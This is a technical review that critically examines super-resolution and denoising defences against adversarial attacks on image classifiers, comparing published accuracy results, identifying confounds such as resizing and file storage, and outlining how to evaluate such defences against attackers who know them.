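Mustafa and colleagues repeated the Inception v3 comparison on 1,000 images that Google Brain organisers had collected for a 2017 NIPS competition on attacks and defences. They did not preselect the images, but the images are easy, and Inception v3 labels 95.9% of them correctly without the defence. The defence lowers accuracy on clean images to 90.9%, a loss of five points compared with three on the preselected images. Random resizing again does slightly better, with 92.0%.

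The defence scores 90.7% against Carlini–Wagner, almost the same as its accuracy on clean images. It scores 70.1% against FGSM with ε = 10, 63.8% against DI²FGSM and 28.7% against DI²FGSM with momentum. Pixel deflection scores lower on all four attacks, at 84.9%, 54.2%, 54.6% and 20.4% respectively. The defence needs its denoiser to beat pixel deflection against DI²FGSM, because super-resolution alone scores only 48.9%.

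In a further test, Mustafa and colleagues ran PGD with ε = 8 against ResNet-50, Inception v3 or DenseNet-121, applied the defence, and used one of the other two classifiers to label the cleaned images. Accuracy ranged from 72.8% to 84.7%, lower than the 92–96% they report for iterative attacks on a known classifier. They nevertheless take these results as evidence that the defence does better when the attacker does not know the classifier.

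The transfer test also lacks a baseline. Mustafa and colleagues do not report the second classifier's accuracy without the defence, which may have been just as high. When Xie and colleagues ran I-FGSM against one ordinary network and tested the images on another, the second network labelled 78% to 91% of them correctly with no defence, even though the budget was almost twice as large. The comparison is rough because the networks and image sets differ, but the transfer test provides little evidence that the defence helped.

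### Shrinking the super-resolution network

EDSR is far too large for a camera or a small robot. *Super-Efficient Super Resolution for Fast Adversarial Defense at the Edge* (Bhardwaj, Gope and colleagues, 2021), a study from the chip designer Arm, tested whether a much smaller network protects equally well. EDSR has about 42 million parameters and needs 3,400 billion multiply-accumulate operations (each a multiplication followed by an addition) to double the width and height of a 299 by 299 image. The smallest network in the study, SESR-M2, has 10,608 parameters and needs 0.95 billion operations, about 3,600 times fewer.

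SESR stands for super-efficient super-resolution. During training, each of its blocks applies one convolution that expands the image's feature maps into a much larger number, then a second that reduces them again. There is no non-linear function between the two. If W₁ and W₂ stand for the two convolutions, then

W₂(W₁x) = (W₂W₁)x,

and W₂W₁ is itself a single small convolution. Engineers can therefore train a large network, which is easier to optimise, and multiply out each block afterwards to get a small one that computes exactly the same function.

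The defence in this study applies JPEG compression, then wavelet denoising, then ×2 super-resolution. Bhardwaj and colleagues again used 5,000 preselected ImageNet images per classifier and set ε to 8/255 for every attack. They assume a gray-box attacker, arguing that a company can keep the super-resolution network hidden inside a device. This secrecy matters a lot because in the 2019 tests, accuracy under I-FGSM fell from 90.1% to 30.7% when the attacker knew the defence.

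The table shows the percentage of attacked images labelled correctly. FSRCNN is a small, older network, and nearest-neighbour enlargement repeats each pixel. All rows except the first include JPEG compression and denoising.

| Enlargement | Parameters | ResNet-50, PGD | ResNet-50, DI²FGSM | Inception-V3, PGD | Inception-V3, DI²FGSM | MobileNet-V2, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 17.1 | 0.2 | 10.2 | 0.5 | 6.0 |
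| Nearest-neighbour | – | 31.5 | 20.7 | 69.2 | 51.6 | 15.9 |
| SESR-M2 | 10,608 | 49.7 | 31.2 | 69.5 | 54.6 | 34.7 |
| FSRCNN | 24,336 | 49.8 | 31.2 | 69.9 | 54.2 | 35.0 |
| EDSR | 42 million | 46.4 | 30.5 | 69.6 | 55.4 | 32.5 |

The tiny networks protect as well as the huge one, EDSR. On Inception-V3 their accuracies are mostly within a point of each other, and on ResNet-50 SESR-M2 beats EDSR by 3.2 points under PGD. Yet EDSR produces better pictures, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 35.03 decibels on the DIV2K photographs, compared with 33.26 for SESR-M2. Sun and colleagues likewise found on portraits that better restoration does not mean better purification.

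JPEG compression accounts for the small networks' lead. Without it, SESR-M2 scores 44.9% on ResNet-50 under PGD and EDSR scores 46.7%. Compression adds almost five points for SESR-M2 and nothing for EDSR, although Bhardwaj and colleagues describe it as a consistent improvement. A plausible reason is that EDSR reproduces fine detail better, including compression artefacts.

MobileNet-V2, a compact classifier for phones and other small devices, is much harder to protect. Its best score is 44% under APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, compared with 52% for ResNet-50 and 72% for Inception-V3. No super-resolution network raises its accuracy above 20% under FGSM. This is a problem for the whole approach, because MobileNet-V2 is the only one of the three classifiers that Bhardwaj and colleagues considered for their smallest chip.

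### The cost on a small chip

That chip is the Ethos-U55, an Arm accelerator for microcontrollers. Bhardwaj and colleagues used Arm's performance estimator rather than timing a physical device. Classifying one enlarged image with MobileNet-V2 takes 46 milliseconds. FSRCNN adds 144 milliseconds, for a total of 190, while SESR-M2 adds 20, for a total of 66. The chip can therefore process 15 images a second with SESR-M2, compared with 5 with FSRCNN. EDSR would need about 14 seconds per image even at the chip's peak rate of half a trillion operations a second.

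The total of 66 milliseconds covers super-resolution and classification but not JPEG compression or denoising. MobileNet-V2 needs about 0.3 billion multiply-accumulate operations for its usual 224 by 224 image and 2.1 billion for a 598 by 598 image. With SESR-M2 included, the protected system does about ten times as much arithmetic as the unprotected one. Most of the extra work is in the classifier, so shrinking the super-resolution network further would save little.

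### Why the two studies disagree

Mustafa and colleagues (2019) report 92.3% accuracy for ResNet-50 under I-FGSM. Bhardwaj and colleagues at Arm, also using EDSR and a wavelet denoiser, report 46.4% under PGD, which is nearly the same attack. The attack budget does not explain the gap, because the 2019 study allowed larger changes, up to 16 steps out of 255 compared with 8 in the Arm study. The added JPEG compression does not explain it either, because it made no difference to EDSR on ResNet-50.

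The number of attack steps may explain part of it, because an attack with very few steps would overfit less and so survive the defence better, as FGSM does. Neither study gives a step count for these runs. The Arm study used the Torchattacks software library (Kim, 2020). Kim's sample code for PGD takes two steps of 4/255 in one place and seven steps of 2/255 in another, while the library's current documentation sets ten steps by default.

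The Arm attacks appear to have run for too few steps. PGD left undefended ResNet-50 with 17.1% accuracy. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), 20 steps of PGD reduced the same type of network to 0.13%, though with a different norm and budget. In the Arm study, APGD left MobileNet-V2 with 30.8% accuracy, compared with 6.0% for PGD, although APGD is supposed to be the stronger attack. The 2019 I-FGSM attack was not at full strength either. It left Inception v3 with 11.4% accuracy, whereas Xie and colleagues, with a slightly smaller budget and about 18 steps, left it with 0.1%.

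Step counts cannot fully explain the gap, because it is just as clear for FGSM, which has only one step. Interpolating between the 2019 results for ε = 5 and ε = 10 gives about 70% for ResNet-50 at ε = 8, compared with 31% in the Arm study. For Inception v3, the figures are about 83% and 60%.

Image size probably explains some of this. Bhardwaj and colleagues enlarged every image from 299 to 598 pixels a side, even for ResNet-50 and MobileNet-V2, which usually take 224-pixel images. These two classifiers therefore received images 2.7 times their usual width, compared with twice the usual width for Inception-V3. The feature maps that Mustafa and colleagues show for ResNet-50 match a 224-pixel input, which ×2 enlargement would increase to 448 pixels.

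Classifiers tolerate doubling an image's dimensions much better than tripling them. In a trial by Mustafa and colleagues on 500 images, the clean accuracy of Inception v3 was 97.2% at a scale factor of 2, 79.0% at 3 and 59.2% at 4. A mismatch in size would explain why the studies differ more on ResNet-50 than on Inception v3, and may partly explain why MobileNet-V2 did so badly.

The Arm study does not report accuracy on clean images with the defence in place, so it is unclear how many of the errors come from perturbations that survived and how many from the defence itself. About 20 points of the gap on Inception v3 also remain unexplained. The studies used different attack software and possibly different trained weights, and only a rerun with the same images, weights and step counts would separate these causes. Until then, 92% is better read as the defence's accuracy against one implementation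 of I-FGSM than as a general gray-box accuracy.

### Simpler defences on compact classifiers

*Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues, 2026) supports the finding that compact classifiers are hard to protect, though it did not test super-resolution. It compared ResNet-50 with two compact networks, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, which save computation with depthwise-separable convolutions. These filter each feature map separately and then mix the results. The defences were blurring, JPEG compression, median filtering, using fewer brightness levels, shrinking and re-enlarging, and a combination of blurring and JPEG. The study used only the FGSM attack, on 500 images that all three classifiers labelled correctly.

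At the smallest budget, the best defence recovered 52.2% of the images for ResNet-50 and 26.0% for MobileNetV2. At larger budgets, recovery for MobileNetV2 stayed below 9%. These scores are stricter than those in the earlier studies. The published formula divides by all images, but the figures fit division by the number of fooled images. FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on 471 of the 500 images, and recovering 246 of those gives 52.2%. Mukta and colleagues state that nobody had tested preprocessing defences on networks like MobileNetV2 before, but Bhardwaj and colleagues had tested them on MobileNet-V2 five years earlier.

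No defence recovered more than 0.6% accuracy for EfficientNetB0, which is hard to believe. At the smallest budget, the attack changes each pixel value by at most about 1 out of 255, so a clean image and its attacked version should look nearly the same after compression. Yet the network labelled 80.4% of clean images correctly after JPEG compression at quality 50, and only 0.6% of attacked ones. The reported signal-to-noise ratio for this network is also 4.56 decibels at every budget, which would mean that the attacked images barely resembled the originals. Mukta and colleagues attribute this ratio to the network's internal scaling of pixel values and leave it out of their image-quality comparison, but they keep the accuracy results. A mistake in the pixel scale could explain both the low accuracy and the constant ratio.

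They also propose detecting attacks by classifying each image before and after preprocessing and rejecting it if the two outputs differ a lot. But they report that preprocessing substantially changes the outputs for clean images and leaves those for attacked images largely unchanged, so this rule would tend to reject the clean ones.

In a gray-box test, stronger attacks often do less damage than FGSM. In the 2019 study, Inception v3 with JPEG compression scored 48.8% against FGSM and 77.5% against I-FGSM, and in the Arm study every defended classifier did better under PGD than under FGSM. Mukta and colleagues argue that their scores are upper bounds because FGSM is the weakest attack and any stronger one would do more damage, but this reasoning is better suited to an attacker who knows the defence.

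## Checking whether the gain comes from projection or from resizing

Mustafa and colleagues attribute the recovered accuracy to a projection onto the natural image manifold. A simpler explanation is that adversarial perturbations are fragile. An attack tunes them to exact pixel values at one image size, so any enlargement, rounding or change of file format may spoil them, whether or not the result looks more like a natural image.

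If projection explains the gain, a trained network should protect much better than ordinary enlargement, the protection should remain after the image is shrunk back to its original size, and a second pass through the network should change the image very little. If fragility explains the gain, crude resizing should provide most of it.

### The detector test

To test the manifold claim, Mustafa and colleagues built a detector by retraining the last two blocks of Inception v3 on 10,000 pairs of clean and attacked images, covering all the attacks in their study. The detector distinguished clean images from attacked ones with 99.6% accuracy. It labelled about 91% of the images that had gone through the defence as clean. Mustafa and colleagues conclude that the vast majority of restored images lie on the natural image manifold.

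The test shows that the defence removes or hides most of what the detector relied on, but it doesn't show where the manifold is. The detector was trained only on photographs with and without a perturbation, so its training doesn't determine how it labels an unnatural picture that has no perturbation, such as a blocky enlargement. A "clean" label means only that the image is more like the unattacked training images than the attacked ones.

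The detector also shares most of its layers with the classifier under attack. If enlargement stops the perturbation from triggering Inception v3's early filters, the detector loses its signal for the same reason the classifier recovers. Running the detector on images enlarged by ordinary interpolation would have tested this, but Mustafa and colleagues don't report doing so. They also don't report how often the detector labels super-resolved clean images as clean, which is the baseline for the 91%.

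Comparing the detector's output with the classifier's accuracy gives another reason for caution. The defence restores the right label for about 83% of images, averaged over the nine attack settings for Inception v3. If the detector's test images came equally from all nine settings, the detector passed at least 8% of them as clean even though they still fooled the classifier.

Mustafa and colleagues also plot the features of 100 images in three dimensions, where the restored images fall among the clean ones. The features come from the detector's last layer, so the plot is not independent evidence.

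### Enlarging the image without a network

The best evidence comes from interpolation tests in the same study. Mustafa and colleagues enlarged attacked images from the 2017 NIPS competition with three ordinary methods and classified the results with Inception v3. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour doubling, copies each pixel into a two-by-two block. The table compares nearest-neighbour doubling with super-resolution without the denoiser. The last column shows the accuracy gain from doubling as a share of the gain from super-resolution.

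| Attack | No defence | Doubled, then halved | Doubled | Super-resolution | Share of gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.9 | 93.5 | 94.9 | 90.4 | – |
| I-FGSM | 10.1 | 45.9 | 86.4 | 89.7 | 96% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.3 | 44.4 | 82.5 | 90.5 | 91% |
| FGSM, ε = 2 | 22.1 | 25.9 | 74.2 | 87.1 | 80% |
| DI²FGSM | 1.7 | 5.8 | 36.0 | 48.9 | 73% |
| FGSM, ε = 10 | 23.1 | 16.8 | 52.9 | 69.8 | 64% |
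| MDI²FGSM | 0.6 | 3.8 | 16.1 | 26.1 | 61% |

Doubling the image's width and height by copying pixels gives more than 90% of the gain against Carlini–Wagner and I-FGSM, and more than 60% against the attacks that are hardest to undo. The copying removes none of the perturbation, because each pixel becomes a block of four identical pixels, and keeping one from each block would give back the attacked image exactly. The largest change to any pixel stays the same, and the ℓ2 length of the perturbation doubles. The blocky result is also no closer to the natural image manifold under any reasonable definition of it. Recovering the correct label is therefore poor evidence that a defence has removed the perturbation or projected the image onto that manifold.

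Resizing can stop a perturbation from working without removing it. Suppose an attack changes four neighbouring pixels by +2, −2, +2 and −2, and a filter subtracts the right-hand pixel of each pair from the left-hand one, moving two pixels at a time. The filter's output changes by 4 at both positions. If the image is then doubled in width by repeating each pixel, the changes become +2, +2, −2, −2, +2, +2, −2, −2, and they no longer affect the filter's output. The first layer of Inception v3 also moves its filters two pixels at a time, but they are three pixels wide, so the cancellation there would be only partial.

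Doubling also gives higher accuracy on clean images, at 94.9% compared with 90.4% for super-resolution. Both methods give the classifier images of the same size, so super-resolution's extra loss of accuracy must come from what the network does to the picture or from how the images were stored. Against Carlini–Wagner, super-resolution classifies more images correctly overall only if more than about 36% of incoming images are attacked.

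The network does improve on plain resizing, however. With doubling, the Carlini–Wagner attack lowers accuracy by 12.4 points compared with clean images, but with super-resolution it makes no difference. For FGSM with ε = 10, the drop is 42.0 points with doubling and 20.6 with super-resolution. Smoothing does not explain this advantage, because bilinear and bicubic interpolation, which blend neighbouring pixels, do slightly worse than nearest-neighbour on every attack in the table. The network must be changing the image in a way that plain interpolation does not, but we can't tell from these figures whether that change is a projection.

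Results on other classifiers favour the super-resolution network more. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran a similar comparison after JPEG compression and denoising. On Inception-V3, nearest-neighbour enlargement came within four points of EDSR against every attack, but on ResNet-50 it was 10 to 16 points behind. They conclude that the defence still needs a learned network, especially for compact classifiers.

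That conclusion may be right, but the two classifiers may simply be bad at recognising large, blocky pictures. Bhardwaj and colleagues gave ResNet-50 and MobileNet-V2 images 2.7 times their usual width, and did not report clean accuracy or try a smooth interpolation. Under the APGD attack, MobileNet-V2 scored 30.8% with no defence but only 21.1% with nearest-neighbour enlargement, which suggests that the enlargement itself hurt recognition. A network with about 10,600 parameters protected these classifiers as well as EDSR did, so whatever the network contributes here requires little knowledge of photographs.

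### A round trip that should change nothing

In the column for images doubled and then halved, accuracy under Carlini–Wagner rises from 0.3% to 44.4%, and clean accuracy falls by 2.4 points. This is odd because nearest-neighbour halving keeps one pixel from each two-by-two block, and all four are copies of the same original pixel. If the two steps line up, the output should be identical to the input. Mustafa and colleagues do not comment on this, so the explanations below are inferences.

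Rounding is one possible source of the gain. Attack software usually works with fractional pixel values, while an ordinary image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. The original photograph has whole-number values, so rounding removes any change smaller than 0.5. A 299 by 299 colour image has 268,203 values, and changing every one by 0.5 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.0 when pixels are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

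Minimal-change attacks work in this range. *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) describes one that fooled Inception v3 on 1,000 images from the same competition with changes whose average ℓ2 length was only 0.28. It rounded the image at every step so that later steps could compensate for the rounding. When it rounded only at the end, the average length was about 1.43, five times as large. Saving the image could easily remove much of the effect of an attack that ignores rounding, such as Carlini–Wagner.

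Rounding cannot explain all the gains in the column, though. The round trip also raises accuracy under I-FGSM from 10.1% to 45.9%, and under the momentum version from 1.4% to 41.0%. Those attacks could change a pixel by up to 16 steps, so a rounding error of half a step should matter little. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) similarly found that rounding a network's internal values brought the values for attacked images closer to those for clean images only when ε was small.

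JPEG storage fits the results for these two attacks better, if the interpolation tests used JPEG files as the released code does. On these images, the JPEG compression defence alone raises accuracy to 75.8% under I-FGSM and 76.3% under Carlini–Wagner, and lowers clean accuracy to 89.7%. The lighter compression normally used to save pictures would plausibly have a similar but smaller effect. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) reports that JPEG can alter an image enough to corrupt the features a network extracts from it.

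The same study found that resizing functions differ between software libraries and that small differences change the extracted features, so a mismatch in sampling positions could matter here too. With nearest-neighbour resizing, however, it would matter only if something like the intermediate size were wrong, for example not exactly double, because picking any one pixel from each block returns the original image.

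None of these causes explains the result for FGSM with ε = 10, where the round trip lowers accuracy from 23.1% to 16.8%. Weakening a perturbation should raise accuracy, and JPEG compression does raise it, to 43.5%. The bilinear and bicubic round trips do change pixels, but they give almost the same accuracy as the nearest-neighbour one, with 15.7% and 16.2% against FGSM and 41.9% and 39.6% against Carlini–Wagner. This suggests that something common to all three affected accuracy more than the interpolation did. It could be the file format, or the undefended figures may come from a different batch of attacked images.

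If the same handling affected the super-resolution test, it may explain much of the defence's apparent success. Of the 90.2 points gained against Carlini–Wagner, the round trip accounts for 44.1, the larger image for 38.1, and the network for 8.0. The split depends on the order in which one adds the steps, but the network's part is small.

A more recent experiment, in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), supports the idea that storage alone can undo attacks. Dai and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, at ε = 8/255. Converting the attacked images back to ordinary RGB values alone raised accuracy to 38.25%. They describe this as about 38% of the attacks failing, but the true share may be nearer half, because they do not seem to have selected only images that the model classified correctly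 before the attack. They attribute the failures to adversarial images lying close to the decision boundary, and warn that an adaptive attack can easily get round the conversion.

In the same test, a diffusion-based super-resolution network, which builds its output by removing noise in 15 steps, scored 41.23% on its own, only three points more than the conversion. A slight blur scored 55.85%, although blurring makes a picture less like a sharp photograph. Dai and colleagues get good results by applying super-resolution after the blur, but the network's score on its own is hard to reconcile with the claim that super-resolution projects attacked images onto the manifold.

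### How far to enlarge the image

The 500-image trial in which clean accuracy fell at larger scale factors also included two attacks. The table shows the percentage of images that Inception v3 labelled correctly.

| Scale factor | Clean | FGSM | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×2 | 97.2 | 92.9 | 95.8 |
| ×3 | 79.0 | 76.2 | 77.7 |
| ×4 | 59.2 | 58.8 | 58.9 |

Larger scale factors make the classifier much less accurate but leave the attacks with little further effect. The FGSM attack lowers accuracy by 4.3 points relative to clean images at ×2, and by 0.4 at ×4, where nearly all the errors come from the defence. This would be expected if a perturbation works only near the image size at which the attacker computed it. More effective projection at larger scale factors is a less likely explanation, because a projection onto natural images should not lower accuracy on natural images by 38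 points.

The loss is more likely to come from the size of the image than from the high-frequency detail that larger scale factors introduce, which is the cause Mustafa and colleagues suggest. In *Adversarial Purification via Super-Resolution and Diffusion*, Park, Park and colleagues (2025) shrink the super-resolved image back to its original size before further purification and classification. In their tests on ResNet-50, clean accuracy was 72.97% at ×2, 72.41% at ×4 and 71.26% at ×8, a drop of less than two points. Shrinking also removes much of the added detail, so this comparison does not fully separate the two causes. Testing nearest-neighbour enlargement at ×4 would separate them, because it enlarges the image without adding new texture.

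Research on image size helps to explain why doubling an image's size reduces accuracy so little. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, point out that classifiers usually train on random crops stretched to a fixed size, which makes objects look larger. At test time, the classifier receives a central crop, in which the same object appears at about 0.80 times its average training size. Enlarging the test image somewhat therefore corrects this mismatch. By this estimate, doubling makes objects about 1.6 times their average training size, and a scale factor of 4 makes them about 3.2 times.

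Touvron and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on 224-pixel images. It scored 77.0% at 224 pixels, 78.4% at 288 and 76.6% at 448, so doubling the width lowered the score by only 0.4 points. However, they made the larger inputs from larger photographs, which contained real detail that a defender enlarging a small image would not have. They also found that larger inputs shift the distribution of values after average pooling away from the one the last layer was trained on. Retraining the last few layers at the new size corrects this. A defender could do the same, but the defence would then require changing the classifier.

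### Returning the image to its original size

If the larger size provides most of the protection, super-resolution should do much worse once the image is shrunk back to its original size. Park and colleagues tested this as a baseline for their combined method. They attacked ResNet-50 with 100 steps of PGD at ε = 4/255, using an attacker that did not know about the defence. They then doubled the size of each image with the network ESRGAN, shrank it back and classified it. Accuracy on attacked images rose from 0% to 30.70%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 76.13% to 73.68%.

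That is about 40% of the images that ResNet-50 labelled correctly before the attack. In the 2019 study, where ResNet-50 received the enlarged image, super-resolution alone recovered 91.0% under I-FGSM, with an attack budget up to four times as large. The networks and attack settings differ, so the shrinking may not explain the entire gap. But 40% is close to what Mustafa and colleagues got from interpolation without a super-resolution network. In their three tests on Inception v3, enlarging images to double size and shrinking them back scored between 37.5% and 45.9% under I-FGSM.

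Shrinking is a hard test for super-resolution because training teaches the network to produce images that shrink back to its input. If it always did so, shrinking would return the attacked image with its perturbation intact. The 30.70% comes from the ways the network departs from its input, plus any effect of rounding and of a different shrinking method.

Park and colleagues found some evidence that these departures are useful. They used the internal features of VGG-19, another classifier, to measure how far each processed image was from the clean original. Super-resolution followed by shrinking reduced this distance at every layer they measured. In the early layers, which respond to fine detail, one pass reduced it more than purification with a diffusion model, a generator that adds random noise to an image and then removes it. This is the best direct evidence that super-resolution partly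 restores what the attack damaged.

Many super-resolution networks, including ESRGAN, learn by matching VGG features, so a distance measured with VGG features is likely to favour them. Park and colleagues did not report this distance for plain interpolation.

### Repeated passes and distance from the original

Applying a projection a second time should change nothing, because the first pass already puts the point in the target set. Park and colleagues applied super-resolution and shrinking to attacked images once, twice and three times. The mean squared error relative to the clean originals increased with each pass, while the classifier's loss on the true label fell and then levelled off. Accuracy on attacked images rose towards a limit, and accuracy on clean images fell.

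The network therefore keeps altering the image, which a true projection would not do. Some of the change may come from repeated resizing, but the falling accuracy on clean images shows that the process also damages them. Park and colleagues compare repeated super-resolution to model inversion, which generates images by adjusting them to lower a classifier's loss. They conjecture that repeated super-resolution also pushes images towards a confident label and away from the original.

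Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, tested this more systematically on diffusion models, which researchers had also credited with bringing attacked images back towards clean ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs, purification with the standard method raised the average ℓ2 distance to the clean image from 1.08 to 3.64. It also lowered structural similarity, a measure of how alike two pictures look, from 0.965 to 0.796. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, purification made the classifier more accurate even though it moved the images further from the originals.

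An image can move far from the original and end up as a different natural picture, so distance from the original doesn't measure distance from the manifold. Liu and Wei therefore also compared whole sets of images, using a standard score of how closely one set resembles another. Purification made the attacked set more like the clean set, but across methods and settings, a closer match did not reliably go with better protection. Nobody has published the same comparison for the 2019 defence, though it would be easy to run. The result for diffusion models is a good reason not to assume that more natural-looking output is safer.

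### Controls to run

Anyone testing super-resolution as a defence can separate these effects with a few extra runs:

- **Storage alone.** Save and reload the attacked images in the defence's file format, with no other processing, and use that accuracy as the baseline. The attack should also round pixel values as it runs, so that saving the image does not undo it.
- **Interpolation.** Replace the network with nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic enlargement at the same scale factor, keeping every other step the same. Run the detector on these images too, if the test uses one.
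- **Output size.** Classify each result both at the larger size and after shrinking it back.
- **Clean images.** Report clean accuracy for every variant, including the interpolated ones.
- **Distance and repetition.** Measure how far each output is from the clean image processed in the same way, then send the output through the network again and measure the further change.
- **Sturdier perturbations.** Include attacks that can survive ordinary image processing, even if the attacker does not know about the defence. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), a test of purifiers for models that read screens and documents, uses attacks optimised to withstand random JPEG compression, rescaling, noise and blur, and scores each defence on the attack that does it the most damage.

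## Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Almost all the results so far assume a gray-box attacker. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, argue that security against such an attacker "is not useful". Any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place and try to get round it. Carlini had earlier helped define the unaware attacker as a deliberately weak opponent, to show that some defences failed even against this one.

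The toy classifier from the first section shows how little a gray-box test can reveal. It gave a photograph of a cat a score of +10, and an attack aligned with its weights lowered the score by 30. Suppose a defence rearranges the image so that the complete system is still a linear classifier with weights of the same size, but only 60% of them keep their original sign. The old perturbation now pushes 60% of the contributions down and 40% up, so the score falls by only 20% of 30, or 6, and the image is still classified as a cat. An attacker who computes the perturbation from the new weights still lowers the score by 30, so the defence blocks the gray-box attack but adds no security against an attacker who knows about it.

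### Computing gradients through the defence

An adaptive attack needs the gradient of the loss for the whole system, L(C(M(D(x))), y), where D is the wavelet denoiser, M the super-resolution network and C the classifier. M and C are ordinary neural networks, and the software that trains them also computes their gradients. But Mustafa and colleagues say the denoiser makes their pipeline non-differentiable and therefore difficult to bypass.

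The denoiser is a smaller obstacle than this suggests. Colour conversion and the wavelet transform are linear, and soft thresholding is a continuous function whose slope is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, so an attacker can rewrite these steps in software that computes gradients. The main difficulty is the zero slope. In smooth parts of the image the denoiser deletes most coefficients, which leaves the gradient there too close to zero to guide the attack.

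Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced a method for steps like this, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real defence forwards, so that it always knows the true output, and uses a differentiable stand-in only when it computes the gradient backwards. A denoiser returns an image close to its input, so the simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. For this defence the approximation is

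∇ₓL(C(M(D(x))), y) ≈ ∇ᵤL(C(M(u)), y), evaluated at u = D(x).

The same stand-in works for rounding and JPEG compression. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in on the forward pass as well as the backward pass made the attack many times less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another.

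In the quiet sub-band from the section on building the defence, an attacker can get a pattern past the denoiser by making it stronger. The coefficients were 0.05, −0.04, 0.04 and −0.05, and the denoiser deleted all four because the threshold was about 0.075. If the attacker doubles them, their average square rises from 0.00205 to 0.0082, the threshold falls to about 0.02, and the denoiser keeps most of the pattern as real detail. At the finest wavelet scale, this changes each pixel by at most 6.4 steps out of 255, which is within a budget of 8. While the coefficients are below the threshold, the exact gradient doesn't guide the attack towards this change, but BPDA can.

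An attacker can get useful gradients from the super-resolution network itself, without a stand-in. Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Image Super-Resolution Against Adversarial Attacks*, used gradients from one such network, EDSR, to compute small input changes that ruined its output.

Randomised defences call for a different method, expectation over transformation (EOT). A gradient from one random run may be useless for the next, so the attack averages over many:

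∇E[L(C(t(x)), y)] ≈ (1/k) · (sum of ∇L(C(tᵢ(x)), y) over k random runs tᵢ).

The 2019 defence has no random step. It gives the same output every time, so averaging over its runs changes nothing.

### How to run the test

A defence masks gradients if its gradients are not useful for finding adversarial images. Gradient masking makes a system look robust when adversarial images exist but the attack has failed to find them. Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients for cases where the design of the defence causes this, and list signs that an evaluator can check for. Mustafa and colleagues write that the transformation should ideally be non-differentiable to make attacks harder, which comes close to making gradient masking a design goal.

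The procedure below combines those checks with the four stages that *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) sets out for attacking a defence, and with advice from *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020).

1. **Build one function for the whole system.** It should take the original-size image and return class scores, and include every step, even file storage. Its outputs should match those of the real defence.
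2. **Make it differentiable.** Use true gradients wherever they exist, BPDA for the denoiser and any rounding, and EOT at every attack step if the defence is random.
3. **Try a single step.** An FGSM step along the gradient should do far more damage than random noise of the same size. If it does not, the gradient is probably wrong.
4. **Run many steps.** Increase the number until accuracy stops falling. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000. An iterative attack that does worse than a single step is probably stuck.
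5. **Raise the budget.** Accuracy should keep falling and eventually reach zero, because an attacker with no limit can replace the picture entirely. If accuracy levels off above zero, the attack needs fixing.
6. **Attack without gradients.** Some attacks use only the system's class scores or final labels. The test should also include images computed against the undefended classifier. If either does better than the gradient attack, the defence is masking gradients.
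7. **Combine the results.** Count an image as correctly classified only if it survives every attack.

Tramèr and colleagues add that the attack should be as simple as possible, because a simple attack is easier to diagnose when it fails. They also warn that the loss must be a good proxy for success, or even a perfect search may find images that the classifier still gets right. They argue that no fixed procedure is enough, because each defence needs an attack tuned to it.

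### The 2019 white-box results

Mustafa and colleagues tested the defence against attackers with complete knowledge of the denoiser and the super-resolution network, using the 1,000 images from the 2017 NIPS competition. The table shows the percentage of images labelled correctly. The first column of results is for Inception v3 without the defence.

| Attack | No defence | Defence, gray-box | Defence, white-box |
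|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.9 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| FGSM, ε = 2/255 | 22.1 | 87.5 | 60.7 |
| FGSM, ε = 5/255 | 20.0 | 79.9 | 49.5 |
| FGSM, ε = 10/255 | 23.1 | 70.1 | 36.0 |
| I-FGSM, ε = 16/255 | 10.1 | 90.1 | 30.7 |
| MI-FGSM, ε = 16/255 | 1.4 | 89.8 | 30.6 |

I-FGSM lowers accuracy by less than one point when the attacker ignores the defence, but by 60 points when the attacker knows the defence and accounts for it. It is then no longer one of the easiest attacks to undo, because the attacker fits the perturbation to the whole system, including the defence.

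If the attacks were strong enough to find the adversarial images that exist, about 31% accuracy at a budget of 16/255 would mean that super-resolution had made nearly a third of the images resistant to quite large changes. That would be a considerable achievement for a classifier with no special training.

### Signs that the attacks were too weak

Mustafa and colleagues give two reasons for their claim that the defence does not mask gradients. The first is that iterative attacks beat single-step attacks, as they should when gradients aren't masked. But the results they cite are for undefended classifiers, which have no defence that could mask gradients. The white-box table doesn't compare the two kinds of attack at equal budgets. Accuracy under FGSM, the single-step attack, falls by 2.7 points for each extra 1/255 of budget between 5/255 and 10/255. If accuracy kept falling at that rate,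 it would be about 20% at 16/255, and FGSM would beat both iterative attacks. Running FGSM at 16/255 would settle whether it does.

They also argue that white-box accuracy is lower than gray-box accuracy. This is true of the five attacks in the table but not of their strongest gray-box attack, MDI²FGSM, which lowers accuracy to 28.7% on the same images with the same budget of 16. An attacker who knew nothing about the defence and only allowed for some resizing therefore lowered accuracy two points further than one who knew everything. Full knowledge should give a large advantage, so this result is strong evidence that the white-box attacks were far from optimal.

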